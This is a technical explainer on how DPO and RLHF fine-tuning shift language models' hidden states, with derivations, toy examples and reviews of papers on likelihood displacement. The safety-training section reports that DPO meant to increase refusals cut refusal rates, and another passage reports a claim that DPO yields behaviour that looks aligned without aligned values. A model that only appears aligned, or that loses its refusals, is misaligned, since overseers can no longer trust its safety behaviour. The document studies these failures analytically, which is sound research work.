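# What alignment fine-tuning changes inside a language model: proofs, assumptions and counterexamples

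## Hidden states, preference training and what counts as a consistent change

Alignment fine-tuning is further training given to a language model that has already learned to predict text, so that it follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and refuses dangerous requests. Its effect on behaviour can be seen by comparing answers before and after, but its effect on the model's internal computation is harder to determine, and several papers offer proofs about it. In the best known, *D-STEER* (2025), Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues argue that one widely used method adds roughly the same vector to the model's internal state whatever the prompt. Judging this claim requires knowing what the internal state is and how similar two changes must be to count as the same.

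### From prompt to probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the current vector at that position, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

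The hidden state, which many papers call an activation, is the running vector at a given layer and position, written h(x) for a prompt x. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model of typical size, with 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last position's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from that position.

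The final step turns the last hidden state into scores. Every token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector e_y, and the dot product of h(x) with e_y is that token's score, or logit. A function called softmax raises e (2.718…) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities. Take a hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, 1), and a vocabulary of three tokens: "yes" with unembedding vector (1, 0), "no" with (0, 1) and "maybe" with (−1, 1). The logits are 2, 1 and −1, and the probabilities come out at about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. (Llama-type models rescale the vector just before this step. The "final hidden state" here means the rescaled one.)

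Training changes the weights, which are the numbers in the matrices that the layers apply. The new weights usually produce a different hidden state on the same prompt, and a different hidden state usually produces different output probabilities. The activation shift Δh(x) is the hidden state after training minus the hidden state before training.

The word "usually" is needed in both places. If we double the second number of every hidden state in the toy model and halve the second number of every unembedding vector, the hidden state becomes (2, 2) but all three logits stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the general result that any invertible linear change to the hidden states leaves every probability the same if the unembedding vectors are changed to compensate.

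Hidden states can also change while the weights stay fixed. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) adds a steering vector of chosen strength to the hidden states of all tokens as the model runs, and compares this with methods that train weights. If a steering vector reproduces the behaviour of a fine-tuned model, a shift of that kind is enough to produce the behaviour, but fine-tuning may have produced it differently.

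### Training on demonstrations and on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. It continues ordinary next-token prediction, but on prompts paired with good responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human comparisons of outputs to supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done with GPT-3. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with supervised learning. Labellers then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output people would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,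 Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the supervised model from the first step. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is Rafailov and colleagues' way of pursuing the same objective without a separate reward model. Their derivation is short. For a given reward r, the policy (the model's distribution over answers) that maximises the objective has a known form:

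π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Now assume, with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice, cancels. What remains is a loss that mentions only the model and its reference:

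L_DPO = −E [ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer ("winner") and y_l the dispreferred one ("loser"). π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ, and π_ref is the frozen reference. E is the average over the dataset. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference.

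The margin is the difference between the two log ratios. It equals the model's log-probability gap between the preferred and dispreferred answers, minus the same gap in the reference. The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(β × margin). Suppose the model gives the two answers log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and the reference gives them −11 and −11.5. The gaps are 2 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.5, and with β = 0.1 the loss is about 0.62. At the start of training, the model and reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69. Because the loss depends only on the gaps, it would also be about 0.62 if the model gave −12 and −14, even though the preferred answer would then be less likely than under the reference.

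Laboratories combine these methods in different ways. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model family trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this last method as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer. The open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of DPO, so that the reward applies to the model's own outputs rather than to a fixed set of answers. A theorem about DPO therefore covers at most one stage of a released chat model's training.

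### Directions, rank and concepts

Two vectors have the same direction if they differ only in length, as (1, 2) and (3, 6) do. Cosine similarity compares directions. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for (1, 2) and (3, 6), about 0.71 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), 0 for the perpendicular pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −1 for opposites. In high dimensions, values near zero are common by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. Near-perpendicular concept vectors are therefore weaker evidence of structure than they look, a criticism that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

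Rank extends the comparison to many vectors. If the shifts from many prompts form the columns of a matrix, its rank is the number of independent directions needed to build them all. The columns (1, 1) and (2, 2) give rank 1, while (3, 0) and (0, 1) give rank 2. Rank counts a tiny component the same as a huge one, but singular values measure their sizes. The largest singular value measures how far the columns jointly extend along their dominant direction, and each later one does the same for the best direction perpendicular to those before it. For (3, 0) and (0, 1) the singular values are 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, the total squared length, so the dominant direction captures 90% of it. Effective rank is the number of directions needed to capture a stated share of that total. Here it is 1 at a threshold of 90% and 2 at 95%, so an effective rank means almost nothing without its threshold.

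The expectation that a behaviour corresponds to a direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. As a toy example, if "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3), "king" at (5, 1) and "queen" at (5, 3), the step from male to female is (0, 2) in both pairs. Park and colleagues separate three meanings of the hypothesis, and this example satisfies all of them. The differences lie along one line, a linear formula (the second coordinate) measures the concept, and adding (0, 2) to "king" changes the concept and nothing else.

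The evidence for real models is mixed and varies a good deal by concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. To see why a circle is a problem, suppose a model places winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The step from winter to spring is then (−1, 1), while the step from spring to summer is (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. No single vector means "next season", even though all four points lie in one plane. Many cases support the weak version, but a result for one concept in one model is weak evidence about other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues add that the main theoretical results apply only to the last layer, where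 hidden states are multiplied by unembedding vectors.

### Three grades of consistency

Suppose fine-tuning shifts the hidden state on three prompts. Each pair in the table gives the first two of 4,096 numbers, and the rest are zero.

| What stays the same | Condition for every prompt x | Example shifts | Nonzero singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector | Δh(x) = c | (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, 1) | 3.87 |
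| The direction, with a size that depends on the prompt | Δh(x) = α(x)d, with α(x) > 0 | (2, 1), (4, 2), (1, 0.5) | 5.12 |
| A small subspace | Δh(x) lies in S | (2, 1), (−1, 2), (0, −3) | 3.74 and 2.24 |

Each condition is weaker than the one above it. A constant shift has a fixed direction, and shifts with a fixed direction share a one-dimensional subspace. The converses are false. The shifts (2, 1) and (4, 2) have the same direction but different lengths. The shifts (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (0, −3) have different directions but use only 2 of the 4,096 available dimensions.

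If the shift is constant, subtracting one vector undoes it on every prompt. If only the direction is fixed, undoing the shift also requires knowing its size on each prompt. If the shifts only share a subspace, it requires knowing both the size and the direction within that subspace for each prompt.

A paper can easily report evidence for a weak grade as if it supported a strong one. Any set of shifts has an average, so the existence of an average shift does not show that the shifts are consistent. In the subspace example the average is (0.33, 0), and subtracting it from (0, −3) changes little. A rank of 1 does not distinguish a constant shift from one whose size varies, as the table's first two examples show. It does not establish a common direction either, since (2, 1) and (−2, −1) point in opposite directions and still give rank 1. The rank also cannot exceed the number of prompts, so a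 subspace counts as small only if its dimension is small relative to both the number of prompts and the size of the hidden state.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear change preserves exact rank, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines. By the same reasoning, all three conditions in the table are independent of the coordinates when stated exactly. But no real model meets them exactly. Researchers instead report a high cosine or a dominant singular value, and both depend on the coordinates.

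Papers move between the grades with little warning. Raina and colleagues write the shift as a fixed multiple of a vector in one place and as a vector whose size depends on the prompt in another. Elsewhere they place the combined update in the span of many vectors, one for each training pair. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) write the shift for their own method as α(x, c)d(x, c), where c is the target concept and both size and direction may vary. Any shift fits that formula, so it implies no consistency unless d is restricted.

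### A gradient, a shift and a value

A theorem about a gradient, a claim about the trained model's shift and a claim about the model's values are three different claims.

The gradient of a loss with respect to a hidden state gives the direction in which a tiny change to that state would raise the loss fastest, so the opposite direction lowers it fastest. A theorem about this gradient can be exact, but training changes hidden states only indirectly, by updating the weights. It follows the gradient with respect to the weights, which Rafailov and colleagues also write out. Because every prompt passes through the same weights, the shift on one prompt depends on all the other training pairs and on thousands of successive steps. Jafari and colleagues raise a difficulty that comes earlier in the argument. When the pair of tokens being compared changes from example to example, the exact identity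 behind the gradient result does not by itself imply a common direction.

The shift in a model's hidden states has to be measured by running the model on the same prompts before and after training and subtracting the earlier hidden states from the later ones. The result applies to that model, layer, dataset and set of prompts. Shifts could vary widely even if a theorem about the gradient is correct, and a constant shift could occur where no theorem predicts one.

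Raina and colleagues go further and conclude, partly from the geometry, that DPO teaches models to behave as if they held aligned values without believing in them. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful about their own method, writing that it aligns the model's behaviour with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. Geometry alone isn't enough to get from a claim about behaviour to one about values, because a constant vector added in an early layer could alter everything the later layers compute, and a shift spread over hundreds of directions might change little except tone.

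## The direction in which a preference loss pushes one hidden state

The claim that DPO adds roughly one vector to a model's hidden states starts from a short derivation for a single choice between two tokens. Raina and colleagues give the result, and Jafari and colleagues show the intermediate steps. The derivation is correct, but it describes less of training than it first appears to, and it does not guarantee that the preferred token becomes more likely.

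### One choice between two tokens

Suppose the preferred answer to a prompt x is a single token y_w and the dispreferred answer is a single token y_l. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the dot product of a and b. Softmax gives every token y the log-probability

log π(y | x) = ⟨h(x), e_y⟩ − log S(x)

where S(x) is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. S(x) depends on the prompt and the whole vocabulary, but it is the same number for every token y, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from the other:

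log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) = [⟨h(x), e_w⟩ − log S(x)] − [⟨h(x), e_l⟩ − log S(x)] = ⟨h(x), v⟩

Here e_w and e_l are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens, and v = e_w − e_l is the preference vector. The gap in log-probability between the two tokens is exactly linear in the hidden state.

The DPO loss on the pair is L = −log σ(βm), where m is the margin. The reference model's part of the margin is a constant for each prompt and drops out when we differentiate. Since the derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), the chain rule gives

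∇_h L = −β σ(−βm) v

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes h in the direction +v. The prompt and the state of training affect only the coefficient of v.

At the start of training the margin m is 0 and σ(0) = 1/2, so the gradient is β/2 times as long as v. With β = 0.1, that factor is 0.05. It falls to about 0.027 at a margin of 10 and about 0.0007 at a margin of 50, so a pair that the model already separates well contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If the model ranks the pair worse than the reference does, the margin is negative and the factor rises towards β but never exceeds it. Raina and colleagues summarise the loss as −⟨h(x), v⟩. This is right up to scale while the margin is near zero, where the loss is approximately 0.69 − βm/2, but the true loss flattens as the margin grows.

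The logistic function affects only the size of the push. Any loss that depends on the two answers only through their log-probability gap has a gradient along v. One such loss is IPO, a variant of DPO that penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target value. Its push reverses direction once the margin passes the target.

Raina and colleagues computed the gradient at a grid of points around one hidden state and found that the gradients were nearly parallel. This proves little, because for a fixed pair of tokens the formula makes them parallel whatever the model has learned.

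### What the derivation takes for granted

In the formula, h is the hidden state after the final normalisation, which the unembedding vectors multiply directly. Llama-type models compute it by dividing the last layer's output, u, by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. Differentiating through that step gives the push on u: v is scaled by the gains, its component along u is removed, and the result is divided by the size of u. The direction therefore depends on the prompt even when v does not. With gains of 1 and v = (−1, 1), the push points along (0, 1) if u = (1, 0), but along the perpendicular direction (−1, 0) if u = (0, 1). The effect is smaller in 4,096 dimensions, where two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular and little is removed. In earlier layers the dependence can be much stronger, because the chain rule carries v back through every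 later attention and feed-forward block, and their derivatives vary with the input. Raina and colleagues describe gradients that point along −v "across prompts and layers", but the identity covers only the last hidden state.

The derivation also holds the unembedding vectors still, as Raina and colleagues did in their training runs. If they train too, v changes along the way. With frozen unembedding vectors, and with the starting model as the reference, the margin takes a simple form:

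m = ⟨Δh(x), v⟩

The loss on a pair thus depends only on the component of the activation shift along v, so adding a perpendicular component of any size does not change the loss.

Finally, the derivation assumes that h can move freely, but real training changes h only through shared weights. If h could move freely, gradient descent on one pair would move it in a straight line in the direction of v, more and more slowly.

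### Answers longer than one token

Most preferred and dispreferred answers are sentences or paragraphs. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if each word is one token, the log-probabilities of "I will not help" and "I will gladly help" are each a sum of four terms.

The text before "I" and "will" is the same in both answers, so the model computes the same hidden states and assigns these tokens the same probabilities, and their terms cancel. The text before the third token is also the same, so the model computes the probabilities of "not" and "gladly" from the same hidden state h. The identity therefore applies exactly, with v = e_not − e_gladly.

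The fourth token is "help" in both answers, but now the model has read "not" in one case and "gladly" in the other. The hidden states differ. Calling them h₁ and h₂, the contribution to the gap is

⟨h₁ − h₂, e_help⟩ − log S(h₁) + log S(h₂)

The normalisers no longer cancel, and no preference vector appears. The loss pushes h₁ in the direction e_help − ē₁ and h₂ in the direction −(e_help − ē₂), where ē₁ and ē₂ are the averages of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities at h₁ and h₂. Both directions therefore depend on the preceding text.

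Jafari and colleagues state explicitly that the identity is exact only at the position where the answers first diverge. Raina and colleagues refer to the embedding difference between winning and losing completions, but a completion of many tokens has no single unembedding vector. If two 200-token answers differ at the first token, the identity describes one hidden state, and the other 398 follow the more complicated rule. The push on every one of these states includes the factor βσ(−βm), with m now measured over the whole answers.

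### A wider gap with a less likely preferred token

Even for single tokens, the gap can widen while both probabilities fall. This requires a vocabulary of at least three tokens, because with only two, one probability must rise when the other falls.

Let the preferred token have the unembedding vector (0, 1), the dispreferred token (1, 0) and a third token (−1, 1). Then v = (−1, 1). Start from h = (1, 0) and move along v:

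| Shift added to h | New h | Log-probability gap | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| v | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| 2v | (−1, 2) | 3 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.721 |
| 3v | (−2, 3) | 5 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.880 |

The gap rises steadily from −1 to 5 and, with β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44. The preferred token's probability rises at first, then falls to less than half its original value. Nearly all the probability goes to a token that is not in the training pair.

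The reason is that moving by v adds ⟨e_z, v⟩ to the logit of every token z. That is 1 for the preferred token, −1 for the dispreferred one and 2 for the third, so the third token gains fastest. In general, the preferred token's log-probability changes at the rate

⟨e_w − ē, v⟩

and it falls whenever ⟨e_w, v⟩ is below the average of ⟨e_z, v⟩ over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. At the start this rate is 1.24, and at the end it is −0.88. If h could keep moving along v for ever, all the probability would end up on whichever token has the largest ⟨e_z, v⟩. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there is little reason to expect that to be the preferred one.

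A good outcome can have the same loss. Adding (0, 6) to the original h gives a margin of 6, just as adding 3v does, but raises the preferred token's probability to 0.73. The gradient leads to the bad outcome because moving along +v reaches a given margin with the smallest change to h.

A real model's final normalisation would restrict how the hidden state can move. If we keep the toy hidden state at length 1 and let it only rotate, the preferred token's probability rises to about 0.44, then falls late in training to 0.31 as the gap reaches its maximum. That is still above where it started. The example shows what the loss permits, but we would need experiments to find out how often it happens.

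### Likelihood displacement

Several groups had noticed by 2024 that DPO often makes preferred answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and tried to explain it. They define it as a fall in both the training loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

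Their theory treats the hidden state of every possible text as a separate trainable quantity, as the gradient identity does, but it also lets the unembedding vectors train. For one pair of single-token answers, their theorem can be rearranged to give the rate at which the preferred token's log-probability changes:

βσ(−βm) · [ ⟨e_w − ē, v⟩ + (1 − π_w + π_l) ‖h‖² ]

where π_w and π_l are the current probabilities of the two tokens and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The movement of the hidden state produces the part with v, which is the rate from the toy example. Expanding it gives the two causes that Razin and colleagues identify. One is similarity between the unembedding vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, and the other is the presence of likely tokens whose unembedding vectors point along v. The part with ‖h‖² comes from training the unembedding vectors, and it can never be negative.

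If the hidden state is fixed and only the unembedding vectors train, the preferred token therefore never loses probability. Razin and colleagues use this result to argue against an earlier explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who analysed that case. In the toy example, at h = (−2, 3), the part with v is −0.88 and the other part is about +11.5, so the preferred token's probability would rise instead of fall if the unembedding vectors trained at the same rate as h. A single token is therefore displaced only if the hidden state moves and the effect of that movement outweighs the effect of training the unembedding vectors.

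Experiments by Razin and colleagues show that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred token in real models. Their prompts present a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with a one-token answer. They used supervised fine-tuning to train OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probability of the preferred token fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, but variants such as "yes" took its place. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

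The geometry explains that reversal of meaning. The unembedding vectors of "No" and "Never" have much in common, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. The difference can point mostly away from "No". In the toy example, v = (−1, 1) is the sum of (0, 1), which is the preferred token's own direction, and (−1, 0), which is orthogonal to it. Both components raise the third token's logit. Because the experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, neither conflicts between training examples nor answer length can be responsible for the effect. Base models without the supervised round behaved similarly.

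For longer answers, the theorem adds dot products between the hidden states along the preferred answer and those along the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues turn these into a score for each training pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let A be the sum of the final hidden states along the preferred answer, one for each token it predicts, and B the same sum for the dispreferred answer. Then

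CHES = ⟨A, B⟩ − ‖A‖²

If A = (2, 0) and B = (3, 1), the score is 6 − 4 = 2, and if B = (0, 1), it is −4. A higher score predicts more displacement. In the theorem, each dot product has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The score is a heuristic that sets every coefficient to 1 because most were positive in the models tested.

The score also depends on the assumption that the unembedding matrix is trained. In the proof, these dot products between hidden states come entirely from the update to that matrix, which every position shares. If the unembedding vectors are frozen and the hidden states move freely, the dot products drop out, and only the position where the answers first differ can lower the probability of the preferred answer. So the theory behind CHES and the identity used by Raina and colleagues make different assumptions about what is trained, and neither includes the shared weights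 in the layers below the unembedding matrix.

CHES nevertheless predicts displacement well. Razin and colleagues sorted two common preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement, and training on low-scoring groups made preferred answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which had been proposed earlier as a predictor, predicted almost nothing. Some of CHES's predictive power may come from length, since pairs with high scores often have a longer dispreferred answer, and the researchers used a length-corrected version when filtering data.

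*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement in long answers to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. An answer's total log-probability can therefore fall sharply while the probabilities of most of its tokens change little.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, and tried to make them refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

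The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The training data did not involve helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair widens the gap between two ways of refusing and shifts some of the probability to compliance, much as in the "No" and "Never" experiment. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusals also fell, so the problem is similarity between the answers, whether or not they are refusals.

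Adding a supervised term to the loss also stopped the fall, although filtering raised refusals more. For a single token, the supervised term pushes h along e_w − ē instead of v, which raises the preferred token's log-probability at the rate ‖e_w − ē‖². This rate cannot be negative.

### What later theory adds

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, drop the assumption of freely movable hidden states. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients, with respect to all the model's weights, of the log-probabilities of the two whole answers. To first order, one small DPO step with learning rate η changes the preferred answer's probability by

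ηβσ(−βm) · π(y_w | x) · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

The preferred answer becomes less likely when the inner product of its gradient, g_w, with the dispreferred answer's gradient, g_l, exceeds the squared length of g_w. This requires g_l to be longer than g_w and similar in direction. If g_l is twice as long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. As in the toy example, the expression in brackets started positive and turned negative, and the preferred answers gained probability slowly before losing it.

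However, their corollary that the difference between the two probabilities never shrinks is wrong. In the toy example, this difference shrinks from 0.27 to 0.12 between the second and last rows of the table, while the log-probability gap grows from 1 to 5. Only the log-probability gap must widen, because its first-order change is proportional to ‖g_w − g_l‖².

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but its theorem omits the overlap ⟨g_w, g_l⟩, which causes displacement. The theorem implies that one step on a single pair always makes the preferred answer more likely, and its formula for the change in an answer's probability contains only that answer's own gradient. A one-step experiment gave the same result, but such a test can miss displacement, since the preferred token in the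 toy example also gains probability at first. With many pairs in the batch, Kim and colleagues did see preferred answers lose probability. They attribute this partly to similarity in meaning between answers, which their theorem leaves out.

The same early rise and later fall also occurs in a vision-language model. *ACPO* (2026) reports that under DPO the preferred answer's implicit reward, which is β times its log ratio to the reference, rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the dispreferred answer's fell to −25. A reward of +2 means the preferred answer was still more likely than under the reference, so the run lost some of its earlier gains but did not show displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

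In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) study the end point of training rather than the path. They prove that the DPO loss, which depends only on the answers in the dataset, also follows from a weaker objective that penalises drift from the reference on those answers alone. Suppose some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it, which is likely when the dataset holds two answers per prompt. Then any optimum of the weaker objective gives every answer in the dataset, preferred or not, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. This bound comes from the function t log t behind the Kullback–Leibler penalty, where t is the ratio of new to reference probability. That function is smallest at t = 1/e. Pipano and colleagues replace it with (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1,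 and report less displacement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their condition on where the minimum lies is necessary for avoiding displacement, but they do not show that it is sufficient.

The proof does not show that DPO training must end at such an optimum, since the loss is equally compatible with the original objective. The solution a model reaches depends on its starting point, data and weights. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed explanations and notes that researchers also disagree about how to measure the similarity that makes a pair risky. It also links displacement to the declines in mathematical ability that several groups have seen after DPO. Few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability that leaves the preferred answer will usually go to a wrong one.

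## How a change in weights becomes a shift in activations

Preference training changes weights that all prompts share, so an update from one example changes the hidden states of other prompts as well as its own. How much another prompt's hidden state changes depends on how similar the two prompts' activations are at the layers being trained.

### One trainable layer

Suppose that only the last linear layer trains. It computes h = Wz, where z is the layer's input on a given prompt, and h goes straight to the unembedding vectors. Training example i is a choice between two tokens, with input z_i and preference vector v_i. The loss pushes h along v_i with strength βσ(−β·margin_i), and the chain rule turns this push into a gradient for the weights:

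∇_W L_i = −βσ(−β·margin_i) · v_i z_iᵀ

Here v_i z_iᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number in v_i times the c-th number in z_i. One step of gradient descent on the summed loss, with learning rate η, changes the weights by

ΔW = ηβ Σ_i σ(−β·margin_i) · v_i z_iᵀ

Multiplying ΔW by the input z of any prompt gives the shift on that prompt:

Δh(z) = ηβ Σ_i σ(−β·margin_i) · ⟨z_i, z⟩ · v_i

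This is exact for one layer. Each training example contributes its own preference vector, and it contributes more when the model still separates the pair poorly and when the example's input is similar to z.

For example, take two training examples, one with z₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (2, 0), the other with z₂ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 1), and let ηβσ(−β·margin_i) be 0.1 for both. One step then produces these shifts:

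| Input z | ⟨z₁, z⟩ | ⟨z₂, z⟩ | Shift Δh(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0.2, 0.1) |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−0.2, 0) |

On the last input, training moves the hidden state against v₁, towards the token that the first example was meant to discourage.

With the lower layers frozen, the inputs z_i never change, so further steps alter only the coefficients. Under plain gradient descent, the shift after a whole run is therefore still a sum of terms a_i⟨z_i, z⟩v_i, where a_i is the sum of example i's coefficients over all steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the shift no longer has this form. Answers longer than one token add a term for each token position, with the more complicated pushes described earlier in place of v_i.

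### The neural tangent kernel

In a whole network, the dot product ⟨z_i, z⟩ gives way to a more general measure of similarity. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of h(x) with respect to every trained weight, with one row for each number in h and one column for each weight. A small change Δθ in the weights shifts the hidden state by about J(x)Δθ. One gradient step on example i changes the weights by ηβσ(−β·margin_i) J(x_i)ᵀv_i. Putting the two together and summing over examples gives

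Δh(x) ≈ ηβ Σ_i σ(−β·margin_i) · K(x, x_i) v_i, where K(x, x_i) = J(x)J(x_i)ᵀ

K is the neural tangent kernel. For the single linear layer, K is ⟨z_i, z⟩ times the identity matrix, so it can only rescale v_i or reverse its direction. In general, K is a full matrix (4,096 by 4,096 for a 4,096-dimensional hidden state) and can rotate v_i.

Two linear layers are enough for this to happen. If h = W₂W₁x and both matrices train, then

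K(x, x_i) = ⟨W₁x_i, W₁x⟩ · I + ⟨x_i, x⟩ · W₂W₂ᵀ

Suppose both matrices double the second coordinate and leave the first unchanged, and we train on one example with x_i = (1, 1) and v = (1, 1). To first order, the hidden state shifts in the direction (2, 5) for the prompt (1, 0) and in the direction (5, 8) for the prompt (0, 1). The direction of the shift therefore depends on the prompt, even though the network is linear and there is only one preference vector.

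The kernel in this example also contains the weights, which change during training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) shows that gradient descent on stacked linear layers in general follows coupled nonlinear equations, with up to cubic interactions between the weights, even though the layers' output is linear in the input. The kernel formula is therefore a first-order approximation even for a single step.

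Most papers apply the kernel to logits instead of hidden states. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) studies models that refuse harmless requests. It writes the change in one prompt's log-probabilities after a training step on another prompt as a product of three matrices, plus an error of order η². The rightmost matrix is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training prompt's logits. The middle one, the kernel, carries this over to the other prompt, and the leftmost converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. If the kernel between a dangerous request and a harmless one with similar wording is large, training the model to refuse the dangerous request will also affect its answer to the harmless one. The formula applies directly to a single token, and the paper analyses only the first token of the answer.

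*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition to DPO, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends it to vision-language models. Both use it to study how lowering the probability of dispreferred answers can distort other probabilities. Jian and colleagues' condition for displacement comes from the same decomposition, since their inner product between the gradients of two answers is a kernel value.

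### When the kernel stays stable

To apply the formula to a whole training run using the kernel computed at the start, we must assume that the kernel barely changes during training. The classical justification is that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide, randomly initialised networks, but fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network of finite width. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims to prove that the kernel also stays stable from a pretrained start, including in transformer decoders, if the network is wide enough. Such a limit theorem does not establish whether a 7-billion-parameter model is wide enough.

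*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) points out that many papers assume stability. It also cites Malladi and colleagues, who proved that fine-tuning with suitable prompts can follow the kernel formula under certain conditions, but found in experiments that it does not always do so.

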